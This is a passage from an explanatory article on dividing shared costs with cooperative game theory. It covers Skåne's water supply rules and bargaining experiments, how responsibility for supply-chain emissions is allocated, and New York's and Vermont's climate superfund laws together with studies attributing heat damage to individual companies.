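If costs were divided by population, M would pay 34.22 million kronor for water it could supply itself for 20.81 million. H would also pay almost 4 million more than its stand-alone cost. Dividing costs by demand is somewhat better but still overcharges M by 7.67 million. Under both rules, M in effect pays for pipes to A and T, which have fewer people but lie far from the lakes. T, for instance, adds 14.06 million to the total cost but would pay only 7.07 million if costs were divided by population.

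The separable-costs method, the American planners' rule from the three-town example, first charges each participant its leave-one-out cost, or separable cost. Engineers and economists at the Tennessee Valley Authority developed early forms of the method in the 1930s to divide the cost of dams on the Tennessee River. Tijs and Driessen describe two of these forms, one that splits the remaining cost equally and one that splits it in proportion to what each participant would still save. The modern method refines the second by capping a participant's counted saving when its benefit from the project is less than its stand-alone cost.

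In Skåne the leave-one-out costs add up to 61.38 million, which leaves 22.44 million to divide. Each group pays its leave-one-out cost plus about 47.5 per cent of the difference between that cost and its stand-alone cost. Group A pays 17.36 million plus 47.5 per cent of 4.59 million, or 19.54 million.

The method is popular partly because it requires only 13 of the 63 coalition costs: those of the six single groups, the six sets of five, and all six groups together. But it can miss costs that two groups cause together. Dropping either M or T saves relatively little, because the other would still need water from much the same pipes. The savings from dropping each one alone add up to 26.95 million, but dropping both would save 34.87 million. The method charges M and T 34.48 million together, slightly less than the cost they add, and charges H, K and L 29.80 million for a supply those three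 could build for 27.26 million.

Tijs and Driessen note that in most of the Tennessee problems, the cost a participant added never rose as the coalition grew. When this holds and there are at most four participants, the method always gives a division in the core. Skåne has six groups, and its costs lack this property, since M adds 15.22 million if it joins L alone but 20.81 million, its full stand-alone cost, if it joins H, K and L.

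The Shapley value has the same problem, but milder. It charges H, K and L a total of 27.69 million, 0.43 million more than their stand-alone cost. This is partly because it credits M with the savings M brings to L in orders where those two join first. H and K are better partners for L, and once those three have joined, adding M brings them no further savings.

All three versions of the nucleolus lie in the core, which is why Young and colleagues preferred them. But an excess of 0.43 million seems a weak reason to reject the Shapley value. The excess would disappear if the true stand-alone cost of H, K and L were 2 per cent higher than estimated, and cost estimates for unbuilt pipelines are rarely that accurate.

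### Who pays when the project costs more than planned

Municipalities usually agree on a cost-sharing rule before they build and learn the final cost afterwards, when it is too late to choose an alternative. A rule is monotonic in the total cost if nobody pays less when the total rises while the cost of every smaller coalition stays the same. Without this property, a municipality could pay less because the project wasted money.

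The researchers tested the rules with an overrun of 4 million kronor. The results for K, the smallest group, and M, the largest, were as follows:

| Rule | K before | K after | M before | M after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable costs | 5.62 | 5.46 | 16.66 | 17.31 |
| Shapley value | 6.61 | 7.29 | 16.94 | 17.60 |
| Nucleolus | 5.00 | 4.51 | 18.32 | 19.16 |
| Nucleolus, savings per member | 3.94 | 4.61 | 18.54 | 19.21 |
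| Nucleolus, proportional savings | 3.52 | 4.72 | 18.82 | 19.14 |

Under the nucleolus, K pays almost half a million kronor less when there is an overrun. K also pays slightly less under the separable-costs method. The overrun adds 4 million to K's leave-one-out cost, but it shrinks the remainder from 22.44 to 2.44 million, which reduces K's share of the remainder from 4.80 to 0.64 million.

The core limits how the nucleolus can respond to a cost overrun. Suppose the total came to 87 million kronor. The other five groups could supply themselves without H for 73.97 million, so H must pay at least 13.03 million for the allocation to be in the core. By the same reasoning, L must pay at least 9.58 million. H, K and L together can still pay no more than 27.26 million, which leaves at most 4.65 million for K. Any rule that charged K 5 million before the overrun must therefore lower K's bill to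 stay in the core. Each krona added to the total raises the minimum for both H and L by one krona but does not change the limit for the three together, so the most K can pay falls by two kronor.

(With the full overrun of 4 million, the core is empty. A, H and L would have to pay at least 45.61 million between them, and they could supply themselves for 43.22 million.)

The other two versions of the nucleolus avoid the problem by charging K less to begin with, and Young and colleagues show that both are always monotonic in the total cost. The version based on savings per member splits the overrun equally, as the Shapley value does, so K's 27,000 people pay as much of it as M's 287,000. The version based on proportional savings divides the overrun in proportion to what each group gains from the project, so K pays 1.20 million and M pays 0.32 million. The researchers favoured this version because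 they thought those who gain most from a joint project should bear most of its unexpected costs.

A stricter kind of monotonicity requires that if any coalition becomes cheaper to serve and nothing else changes, none of its members pays more. In *Monotonic Solutions of Cooperative Games* (1985), Young proved that with five or more players, no rule can meet this standard if it always chooses a division in the core when one exists. A five-player example shows why, and is easier to follow in terms of savings. Coalitions not in the table save only what smaller coalitions inside them could save.

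| Coalition | Saving before | Saving after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 |
| All five | 11 | 12 |

In the core, every coalition must receive at least what it could save without the others. Each player belongs to exactly three of the first five coalitions, so adding up what those coalitions receive counts every player's saving three times. Before the change, the five minimums add up to 33, exactly three times the available 11, so no coalition can receive more than its minimum. The only division that satisfies this gives players 1 to 5 savings of 0, 1, 2, 7 and 1. After the change, the minimums add up to 36, exactly three times 12, and the only division in the core is 3, 0, 0, 6 and 3. Players 2 and 4 each save 1 less, although the only change was that two coalitions, both including them, can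 now save more.

A regulator therefore can't promise both that no group will subsidise another and that no party's bill will rise because it helped make a joint project cheaper. The Shapley value meets the second condition, but it sometimes charges a group more than its stand-alone cost, as it did in Skåne. Where the parties are free to leave, keeping the charges in the core, where no group pays more than its stand-alone cost, is probably more important. A regulator who can compel payment has more reason to make sure that nobody loses by cutting costs.

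### What planners agreed on when they bargained

None of this shows which division people would accept. Stahl (1980), in *A Gaming Experiment on Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, tested this with six Swedish planners, five of whom worked in Skåne. Each planner represented one of the six groups and had a sheet listing the cost of every coalition. Planners could register a coalition once its members had agreed how to split its cost, and it took effect after ten minutes unless a member had joined another one by then. The planners played for real money, with one krona representing a million, and kept whatever they saved.

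M and T registered a coalition after three minutes and split their saving equally. H, K and L followed after eight minutes and divided their cost in proportion to their stand-alone costs. This left out A, but adding it to H, K and L would have saved only 0.26 million kronor, and one player remarked that no real municipality would take on another partner for so little. The game ended with 4.80 million kronor of possible savings unused. The six-way "Swedish" division in later comparisons is Stahl's reconstruction, based on what the players said afterwards about how they would have continued.

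Stahl repeated the game in April 1980 with regional planners in Tuscany. Stahl, Wasniowski and Assa then ran it in Poland and Bulgaria (*Cost Allocation in Water Resources*, 1981), partly to see whether planners in socialist economies would bargain differently. The Polish water planners bargained for 70 minutes and went through seven smaller coalitions before all six groups agreed. The Bulgarians first tried to divide the whole bill by population or water demand, but gave up because M would have paid more than its stand-alone cost. They then charged H, K and L together the 27.26 million that those three would have paid without the others, and divided both this and the remaining 56.56 million in proportion to stand-alone costs.

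| Group | Sweden, reconstructed | Poland | Bulgaria | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.15 | 18.80 | 19.23 | 20.01 | 20.35 |
| H | 9.70 | 10.39 | 10.63 | 10.71 | 12.06 |
| K | 6.00 | 5.80 | 6.82 | 6.61 | 5.00 |
| L | 9.10 | 9.42 | 9.81 | 10.37 | 8.61 |
| M | 18.37 | 19.81 | 18.10 | 16.94 | 18.32 |
| T | 19.50 | 19.80 | 19.23 | 19.18 | 19.49 |

The Shapley value and the nucleolus predict the planners' results fairly well. For the Bulgarian planners, the Shapley value's errors total 2.84 million kronor across the six groups, compared with 6.05 million for the nucleolus and about 53 million for population shares. For the Polish planners, the two do about equally well. The Italian result was closer to the Swedish one than to any of the seven rules. Population shares were the worst predictor in all 13 games that Stahl and colleagues ran, including those with students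 and scientists, and shares by demand were the second worst.

Some of the planners' cost divisions were outside the core. In the Swedish and Italian divisions, H paid less than its leave-one-out cost of 9.85 million. The Polish division charged M and T 0.20 million more than their stand-alone cost, but the recorded payments exceed the bill by the same amount, so this may be an arithmetic error. The Bulgarian division is on the edge of the core.

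Teaching may affect whether players reach a division in the core. Stahl (1981, *Cost Allocation in Water Resources*) gave 18 scientists an hour's lecture on the rules, including the core, before they played in three groups. All three groups reached a division in the core, which none of the four earlier groups had done. Stahl thought the players had picked up the idea that everyone should cover at least the cost they add, which is easy to check for one player but much harder to check for every coalition. Twelve players also received a "consultant's report" arguing for a particular rule. They read it briefly at the start and, as far as Stahl could see, never used it in the negotiations.

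These results deserve some caution because planners played only four of the games, one in each country, with 24 people in total. The stakes were also tiny, as all the savings available in the Swedish game came to about 25 kronor, or six US dollars. The planners built up coalitions step by step and split each one's cost by a rule of thumb, often in proportion to stand-alone costs, rather than calculating Shapley values. Their totals came out near the Shapley value, which suggests that they cared about each group's alternatives, but this is weak evidence that they would have accepted the Shapley value as a principle.

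The real municipalities had chosen to divide costs by population, the rule that did worst in every game. Young and colleagues don't find this surprising, because forecasts of demand and of the best size for a project were unreliable, while nobody could dispute the population figures. The players in the games all accepted a sheet of 63 costs, without which M could not easily have proved that it was paying too much.

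### How neutral judges divide money

The planners were bargaining for their own side. A laboratory study by de Clippel and Rozen (2022), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, removed self-interest by asking people to divide money among three others. The judges knew how much each combination of recipients could earn, so they could see who added a lot and who was easy to replace. A formula with a single adjustable number, w, described their choices well:

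share = w × Shapley value + (1 − w) × equal share

If the three recipients earn 60 dollars together and one of them adds nothing to any coalition, the Shapley value gives that person nothing and an equal split gives 20 dollars. A judge with a w of one half would give 10 dollars. De Clippel and Rozen report that the same formula fitted all three versions of the experiment, although the context could change w. The judges therefore rewarded contribution but did not fully accept Shapley's requirement that a player who adds nothing should get nothing. It is unclear whether people sharing a bill would also charge part of it to someone who had added nothing to it.

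Later online experiments with about 150 participants and a wider range of three-player games found less support for the Shapley value. Participants gave far more weight to what each player could earn alone, much as the Swedish and Bulgarian planners had relied on stand-alone costs.

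## Greenhouse gas emissions in supply chains

The engineers in Skåne had to estimate what each of 63 coalitions would have spent. Companies that share responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions can start from a list of their actual emissions, but they have to agree on which companies influenced each item.

Under the GHG Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules, Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own chimneys and vehicles. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from the products it buys and sells. The Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects companies' environmental reports, estimates that Scope 3 makes up three-quarters of a company's emissions on average (cited in *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, 2025).

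One company's Scope 3 emissions are another's Scope 1. If a haulier burns diesel to bring milk to a supermarket, the haulier, the dairy and the supermarket may all report the same emissions. Suppose four firms in a supply chain emit 100 kilograms each, and each reports its own emissions plus those of all its suppliers. Together they report 1,000 kilograms, although they emitted only 400. If eight firms do the same work and emit 50 kilograms each, the reported total rises to 1,800 kilograms, although actual emissions are unchanged. *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* (2023) makes the same point with a similar example, and notes that hundreds of companies can contribute to a technology product.

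This matters if a government wants to tax the companies, because the tax would depend on how many firms divided up the work, but it may not matter if each company only wants to know which emissions it could help reduce.

### Splitting each source of emissions equally

Gopalakrishnan, Granot and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains*, treat the allocation of responsibility for emissions as a cooperative game. They divide a supply chain into processes, each with its own emissions and a set of firms responsible for them. For a group of firms S, the cost function c(S) is the total emissions from every process for which at least one member of S is responsible, counting each process once. The Shapley value then splits the emissions of each process equally among the firms responsible for it.

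Suppose a retailer (A), a food manufacturer (B) and a haulier (C) together cause 20 tonnes of emissions. Deliveries account for 12 tonnes, which all three influence. The retailer sets the delivery times, the manufacturer decides how tightly to pack the goods, and the haulier chooses the trucks. The retailer and the manufacturer jointly choose the packaging, which accounts for 6 tonnes. The retailer's refrigerators account for the other 2.

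| Source | Tonnes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Packaging | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Refrigerators | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

If each firm counted everything it influences, A would report 20 tonnes, B 18 and C 12, or 50 tonnes in total.

The reasoning is the same as for a runway, with sources of emissions in place of stretches of concrete. The sets of firms in this example are nested, like the users of a runway, but the rule would still work if they weren't, for instance if the manufacturer and the haulier shared a source that the retailer had no influence over. As with runways, the division always lies in the core.

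People seem to find this rule obvious once they have the list. In *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*, Dubey (2024) recalls putting such problems to students, fashion designers, actors and politicians who knew no game theory, and says they always gave the equal split. This evidence is anecdotal, and the Montana ranchers mostly chose otherwise.

Dubey also proves that any cooperative game can be written as a list of shared items if some items can have negative costs. For example, the flaw-finding model and the attack tool cause 10 million dollars of defence spending only in combination. This spending can be written as a 10-million item for each company and a shared item of minus 10 million. Each company pays 10 million and gets back 5 million, its half of the shared item, which leaves the 5 million that the Shapley value charges. The negative item is a bookkeeping device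 and would not appear on an actual bill.

### Whether one firm was enough or all were needed

The cost function above treats each responsible firm as if it could cause the emissions without the others. One could equally well assume that they arise only if all the responsible firms take part. Deliveries might require a retailer, a manufacturer and a haulier, so that without any one of them the trucks would stay parked. The two assumptions give very different costs for most coalitions:

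| Coalition | One firm is enough | All are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 |
| B | 18 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 0 |
| A and B | 20 | 8 |
| A and C | 20 | 2 |
| B and C | 18 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 20 | 20 |

The game in the last column is the dual of the other. In the dual, a coalition's cost is how much the original game's total would fall if all the coalition's members were absent. For a single player, this is the leave-one-out cost.

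A game and its dual always have the same Shapley value. The first of the three firms to join adds all 12 tonnes of delivery emissions if one firm is enough, and the last adds them if all three are needed. Each firm has a one-in-three chance of joining first and the same chance of joining last, so its average is 4 tonnes in both cases. More generally, a player adds the same amount to the dual in one joining order as it adds to the original game in the reverse order. The Shapley value gives every order the same weight as its reverse, so the averages are equal.

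This helps in a dispute. The haulier can argue that the retailer would have hired somebody else, and the retailer can argue that the food would have reached shops anyway, but neither argument changes the shares if it applies equally to all the responsible firms.

The nucleolus doesn't have this property. It assigns A, B and C 8, 6 and 6 tonnes if one firm is enough, and 10, 8 and 2 tonnes if all are needed. The share of C, the haulier, is therefore three times as large under the first assumption as under the second, and nobody can test which is right. The core also changes. It is empty under the second assumption, because B and C would each have to be assigned nothing and A at most 2 tonnes, which leaves most of the 20 tonnes unassigned.

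The equal split depends on the firms having interchangeable roles. If deliveries required the retailer and either one of the other two firms, the Shapley value would assign 8 of the 12 tonnes to the retailer and 2 to each of the others. So a list of names is enough to calculate the shares only if no firm on it was harder to replace than the others.

### Incentives to cut emissions

Splitting emissions also splits the reward for reducing them. Suppose a carbon tax charges 60 dollars a tonne, equal to the harm a tonne does. The manufacturer could save a tonne of delivery emissions by packing its goods more tightly, at a cost of 30 dollars. This would be worth doing, but the manufacturer's tax would fall by only 20 dollars, so it has no reason to do it. If the tax charged the haulier for all the delivery emissions, the manufacturer would save no tax.

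Caro, Corbett and colleagues (2011), in *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains*, modelled supply chains in which any combination of firms can influence each process. They found that firms make the best level of effort only if the emissions allocated to them add up to more than the actual total. They call the usual focus on avoiding double counting misguided when the purpose is to set incentives. The published version, *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting*, adds that this holds even when the tax equals the true social cost of carbon.

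In the example, every firm would have to pay the full tax on everything it influences. The three would pay 3,000 dollars in total for emissions that do 1,200 dollars of harm. A government could return the extra 1,800 dollars, but only as fixed payments, because a refund that depended on how much the firms emit would weaken the incentive again.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues instead require the shares to add up to the actual emissions. They consider firms that face a carbon tax, or an internal carbon price in a supply chain led by a company such as Walmart, which they assume wants its suppliers to pollute less. Only the firm itself knows how much it would cost to cut its emissions. They prove that, among all rules whose shares add up to the total, the Shapley value minimises the largest deviation from the socially optimal level of pollution.

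The delivery example shows roughly why. The three firms' shares of a tonne must add up to one, so at least one firm bears a third or less. If a rule charged the retailer for 80 per cent and the other two firms for 10 per cent each, the haulier would gain only 6 dollars from saving a tonne, even if it had the cheapest way to save fuel. With equal shares, each firm would gain 20 dollars, and no other rule can guarantee every firm more than that.

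This is a fairly modest guarantee about the worst case. The manufacturer still wouldn't spend 30 dollars on tighter packing. If a regulator knew that only the manufacturer could cheaply reduce delivery emissions, it would do better to charge the manufacturer for all 12 tonnes. The result also doesn't apply to companies that publish their shares but pay nothing.

### Local, upstream and downstream responsibility

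Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson (2020), in *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains*, use the same kind of cost function, but make the choice of responsible firms explicit. They record it in a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each firm and a column for each process. For a chain in which every firm supplies only the next one, they compare three principles:

- Under local responsibility, each firm answers only for pollution at its own premises.
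- Under upstream responsibility, suppliers also answer for the pollution of the firms that come after them, because their materials and components affect it.
- Under downstream responsibility, buyers also answer for the pollution of the firms that come before them.

The firms are numbered from 1, the first supplier, to n, and cᵢ is the emissions at firm i. The Shapley value divides cᵢ equally among the firms responsible for it. There is one such firm under local responsibility, i under upstream responsibility and n − i + 1 under downstream responsibility. The upstream and downstream formulas came from research on sharing the cost of cleaning a polluted river.

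Ciardiello and colleagues applied the three rules to milk, using emissions estimates from other studies. In grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per litre, the results are:

| Party | Local | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed producer | 284 | 736 | 47 |
| Milk producer | 727 | 452 | 193 |
| Processor | 129 | 88 | 225 |
| Distributor | 108 | 45 | 261 |
| Retailer | 91 | 18 | 306 |
| Consumers | 0 | 0 | 306 |

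The milk producer's own 727 grams of emissions account for much of the difference. Under upstream responsibility, the milk producer shares them with the feed producer, at about 364 grams each. Under downstream responsibility, the milk producer shares them with everyone from the processor to the consumers, at about 145 grams each.

The retailer's share is 17 times as high under downstream responsibility as under upstream responsibility. All three columns are Shapley values, so Shapley's axioms can't be used to choose between them. Ciardiello and colleagues also check the rules against five desirable properties, some of them from earlier work by Gopalakrishnan and colleagues. For example, firms responsible for the same processes should have equal shares, and a firm's share shouldn't rise when emissions rise only in processes it isn't responsible for. All three rules have four of the five properties,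 so those four can't be used to choose between the rules either.

They suggest that the principles could also be mixed. An equal mix of the local and downstream rules would lower the milk producer's share from about 54 to 34 per cent and assign consumers about 11 per cent. Somebody would have to choose the proportions, however.

The fifth property is that at least one firm would owe more in total if it split in two. Ciardiello and colleagues prove that the upstream rule has this property. The local rule lacks it, because a split leaves a firm's total unchanged. Conversely, firms can gain by merging under the upstream rule, as airlines do under the Owen value. If the manufacturer and the haulier in the earlier example merged, they would together owe 9 tonnes instead of 11, and the retailer would owe 11 instead of 9, even though nobody's emissions had changed.

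### Deciding who is responsible

The equal split is therefore easy to calculate only because most of the difficult decisions come before it. Neither the Shapley value nor Dubey's theorem helps decide which firms count as responsible for each process. Dubey takes as given which facilities each player must use. That is reasonable for a runway, where engineers can check what an aircraft needs, but influence over emissions has no such natural limit.

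The GHG Management Institute objects in *What is GHG Accounting?* that many actions influence every unit of indirect emissions, some only slightly, and that one can extend the chains of influence indefinitely. At the extreme, a company could report any emissions anywhere in the world. Each party also becomes less accountable as more parties share responsibility.

An equal split solves the double counting but not this dilution. If twelve firms instead of three counted as responsible for the deliveries, each would owe 1 tonne and save only 5 dollars in tax by preventing a tonne of emissions. The three firms would also have a reason to add others. If they persuaded the regulator to include the truck manufacturer, each would owe 3 tonnes instead of 4. The truck manufacturer, which might have had very little influence, would owe as much as the haulier.

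One response is to give distant firms less weight. Van den Ende, Mandel and Rusinowska, in *Network-based allocation of responsibility for greenhouse gas emissions*, derive a rule with exponential discounting from axioms that they consider consistent with legal ideas of responsibility. If the weight halved with each step away from the haulier, and the manufacturer were one step away and the retailer two, a weighted split of the 12 tonnes would assign about 6.9 to the haulier, 3.4 to the manufacturer and 1.7 to the retailer. Where the list ends then matters less. However, firms can dispute the discount rate, and distance may be a poor measure of influence, since a large retailer can have more control over deliveries than the haulier it hires.

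Another option is to calculate the cost function directly. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) divides a power grid's emissions between generators and electricity users. For each coalition, it simulates how the grid would run with only those members and adds up the emissions. This replaces the list of responsible parties for each source with a physical model. But including electricity users is still a judgement, which the paper defends by arguing that their demand ultimately causes the emissions. Most supply chains have no equivalent of a grid model, and simulating what a retailer would have done without its suppliers would be much more speculative.

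A list with clear rules for who belongs on it is probably more practical for most industries, and perhaps also for AI defence costs, if a regulator could link each cost to particular companies. The rules would need to set a minimum level of influence, and the regulator should ideally decide them before anyone knows the total cost.

### Use in practice

No regulator or company appears to have adopted the Shapley value for supply-chain emissions. Sosic, Cui and colleagues note in *Allocation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Supply Chains* that some allocations already in use are extreme points of the core. In the milk chain under downstream responsibility, one extreme point would charge every firm for exactly its own emissions, as an ordinary carbon tax does, and another would charge consumers for all emissions. The Shapley value is a compromise between these extremes.

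A rival method called E-liability accounting, which Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna proposed in 2021, passes emissions along the chain the way cost accountants pass on expenses. As *AI-driven E-Liability Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes it, each firm adds the emissions it inherits from its suppliers to its own and assigns the total to its products. The liability moves on with the product, so the firms don't count it several times. For milk, all 1,339 grams would end up with the final consumer. The method has the considerable advantage of not needing a list of everyone who influenced each process, but it doesn't determine how much of the final total each firm ought to pay for.

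Canada comes closer to requiring a division of responsibility, because its federal government has pledged since 2016 to consider upstream emissions when it assesses fossil fuel projects. *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* explains that the government could compare a project's attributed emissions with a maximum permissible level, or require the firm to offset them. If several projects in the same chain were each held responsible for all the upstream emissions, the same emissions would be counted more than once, and the government might reject or overcharge some of the projects as a result.

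Gopalakrishnan proposed the nucleolus for this problem instead of the Shapley value. Gopalakrishnan's *Essays on sustainable operations management* (2020) gives the consistency of the nucleolus as one reason, and describes a fast way to calculate it and two simple policies for implementing it. The Canadian pledge doesn't prescribe any game-theoretic rule.

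## Laws that charge fossil fuel producers for climate damage

In 2024, Vermont and New York passed laws to charge fossil fuel producers for the costs of climate change. These are called climate superfund laws, after the US programme that makes polluters pay for cleaning up toxic waste. Both states based each company's share on its emissions. This is much simpler than using the Shapley value, which would require estimating how much damage different groups of companies would have caused on their own.

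### How each state divides the bill

| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to recover | The state treasurer's estimate of what the emissions cost Vermont | 75 billion dollars over 25 years |
| Emissions that count | 1995–2024 | 2000–2024 |
| Companies that pay | Fossil fuel producers and refiners with more than 1 billion tonnes | The same |
| Each company's share | Proportional to its emissions | Proportional to its emissions above 1 billion tonnes |

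Vermont left officials to estimate the total, while New York's legislature wrote a sum into the law. A fixed sum may have little connection with the actual damage, but it gives companies one less thing to contest. New York's law originally counted emissions from 2000 to 2018, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Could Pay Billions Under NY Climate Superfund Law*. Amendments that took effect in February 2025 extended the period to 2024, according to the law firm Manko, Gold, Katcher & Fox.

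The amended text on FindLaw, a legal website, makes companies liable whether or not they were at fault. Write Eᵢ for company i's emissions in billions of tonnes. The company owes

75 billion dollars × (Eᵢ − 1) ÷ (the sum of the same excess for all liable companies)

Suppose three companies emitted 2, 5 and 11 billion tonnes. They exceed the threshold by 1, 4 and 10 billion, so they owe 5, 20 and 50 billion dollars. If all their emissions counted, the smallest would owe 8.3 billion and the largest 45.8 billion. Deducting the first billion tonnes means a company just over the threshold owes very little instead of billions.

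The deduction also favours companies that are split up. If the smallest company had been two companies with 1 billion tonnes each, neither would have owed anything. A company can gain little by splitting now, though, because New York counts only past emissions. By contrast, the Owen value gives airlines an incentive to merge.

The rule needs little data. New York's original text, in the New York State Senate's *The climate change adaptation cost recovery program*, counted 432,180 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for every million barrels of crude oil, so a company reached the threshold with about 2.3 billion barrels. A refiner could ask for a reduction if another liable company had already accounted for the same oil, which avoids the double counting common in supply chains.

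Even this simple rule seems to have contained an error. The original text also counted 53,440 tonnes of emissions for every million cubic feet of gas, but burning that much natural gas releases only about 55 tonnes. At that rate, a company would have reached the threshold with 19 billion cubic feet of gas instead of about 18 trillion. The amended law drops the fixed factors and requires the state's environment department to use factors consistent with an earlier climate law.

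### Two rulings against New York's law

On 31 August 2026, federal judge Brenda Sannes struck down New York's law, ruling that federal law preempts, or overrides, it. Judge Kevin Castel reached the same conclusion on 23 September in a case between the US government and the state. He relied on the Clean Air Act and federal power over foreign affairs (Jones 2026, *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback*). He permanently barred New York from enforcing the law, under which companies would have received their bills by 30 June 2028.

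New York's law was still blocked on 8 November, according to *Climate Superfund Ruling Limits New York Law* (Jones, 2026). *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) suggests that the legal battle may continue. *Federal Judge Strikes Down New York’s Climate Change Superfund Law* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court has also agreed to hear a related case, in which Boulder County in Colorado is suing the oil company Suncor. Vermont was still defending its own law in April 2026. The New York rulings may discourage other states considering similar laws, such as Connecticut, according to *Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case* (Brown, 2026).

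The judges decided whether a state may charge companies for emissions beyond its borders. A federal law with the same formula wouldn't face that objection, so we can learn little about the formula from their decisions.

### When proportional shares match the Shapley value

Whether emissions shares are a good substitute for the Shapley value depends on how damage rises with emissions. Suppose company A emits 1 billion tonnes, company B emits 3 billion, and together they cause 64 million dollars of damage. Proportional shares are always 16 million for A and 48 million for B. The Shapley shares depend on how much damage each would have caused without the other. In million dollars:

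| How damage rises | A alone | B alone | A's Shapley share | B's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to emissions | 16 | 48 | 16 | 48 |
| With the square of emissions | 4 | 36 | 16 | 48 |
| With the cube of emissions | 1 | 27 | 19 | 45 |
| All at once, above 3.5 billion tonnes | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

In the first row, every tonne does the same damage, so the order in which the companies join doesn't matter and the two rules give the same result.

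The two rules also agree in the second row, even though damage there rises faster than emissions. A adds 4 million if it joins first and 28 million if it joins second, so its average is 16 million. With any number of companies, if damage is k times the square of total emissions X, a company that emits x pays k × x × X under both rules. This is because, on average, half of the other companies' emissions come before a company's own. When damage rises with the square of emissions, the damage from an extra tonne grows at a steady rate, so only this average matters.

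The rules give different results when damage rises more steeply. In the third row, A adds 1 million if it joins first but 37 million if it joins second, so it pays the average, 19 million, which is 3 million more than its proportional share. The last row might describe a sea wall that holds until emissions pass a certain level. Neither company's emissions would have flooded the town without the other's, so they pay equal amounts under the Shapley value, although B emitted three times as much as A.

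There is therefore little reason to prefer the Shapley value to emissions shares when damage is gradual. The case for it is much stronger when damage comes suddenly past a threshold, but someone then has to find out where that threshold is.

### Measuring the damage from one producer

Governments first faced this problem in 1997, when Brazil proposed during the Kyoto Protocol negotiations that industrialised countries share the burden of cutting emissions according to how much each had contributed to global warming. Negotiators didn't adopt the formula, but it started a long debate about how to calculate each country's contribution. An obvious method is to run a climate model with everyone's emissions, run it again without one country's, and take the difference. However, each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps slightly less heat than the one before, so the differences need not add up to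 the total warming. Trudinger and Enting compared several methods in 2005, and recent studies of individual companies cite their work.

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the economic losses from extreme heat that each of 111 fossil fuel companies caused between 1991 and 2020. For each company, they:

- removed its emissions from a climate model to see how much cooler the world would have been
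- calculated how this would have changed the five hottest days of the year in each region
- used past data on heat and economic growth to estimate the lost income.

The result is the company's leave-one-out cost. For Chevron it was 1.98 trillion dollars, with a 90 per cent range of 0.79 to 3.57 trillion. All 111 companies together caused about 28 trillion dollars in damage.

The leave-one-out costs nearly add up to the total here, though they often don't in other settings. The five largest emitters' separate costs sum to 9.4 trillion dollars, and their joint cost is about 9 trillion. Investor-owned companies as a group and state-owned companies as a group each account for about 14 trillion, half of the total. The sums are close because losses rose almost in a straight line, by 834 billion dollars for every percentage point of global emissions since 1850. On these estimates, dividing the global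 heat damage by emissions share would give nearly the same result as the Shapley value.

The study removes a company's emissions but doesn't account for how the oil market would have responded. If Chevron had never existed, other companies would probably have sold some of the same oil, and the world would have avoided less damage than the study estimates. Callahan and Mankin also leave out the economic benefits of fossil fuels. Legislators knew of the research before it was published because Mankin, as a witness on Vermont's bill, had submitted their 2024 draft.

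The probability of a single heatwave is harder to divide, since it can rise very steeply as the world warms. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 and 180 producers of fossil fuels and cement in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*. They measured each producer's contribution to global warming by running a climate model without its emissions. Together, the 180 producers caused about 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023.

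The estimate of how much each producer had raised the probability of a heatwave was the average of two calculations. One removed the producer's warming while keeping everyone else's, and the other added it to a world without any of the 180 producers.

With only two producers, this average would equal the Shapley value, because each could only join first or last. With 180 producers, it leaves out all the positions in between, and the error can be large. For example, if damage rose with the cube of emissions and there were many small producers, charges based on the average of the first and last positions would add up to about 50 per cent more than the total damage. Quilcaille and colleagues therefore checked whether the producers' parts, together with those from other causes, added up to the heatwave's total probability. They did so for 213 of 214 heatwaves, and the researchers dropped the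 other one.

A company's emissions can make a heatwave 10,000 times more likely even if the company owes only a tiny share of the damage. In the study, emissions from the smallest producer, a Russian coal company called Elgaugol, made 16 heatwaves at least that much more likely. Suppose that warming raises the chance of a heatwave from one in a billion to one in a hundred. A company responsible for a thousandth of that rise adds a chance of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original chance. Many companies can each pass this threshold for the same heatwave. Saudi Aramco passed it for 51 heatwaves, but its emissions made the 213 heatwaves studied only 0.04 °C hotter on average, according to Carbon Brief. The estimates are quite uncertain, as Scientific American notes, because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

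Quilcaille and colleagues also considered simply using each producer's share of past emissions. They expect this to give similar results for heatwaves, as long as the climate's response to emissions is roughly linear. It would be less reliable for extreme rainfall, which may not respond linearly. It also ignores when the emissions occurred, which matters because oceans and forests have already absorbed part of the carbon dioxide from older emissions.

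### Advantages and drawbacks of proportional shares

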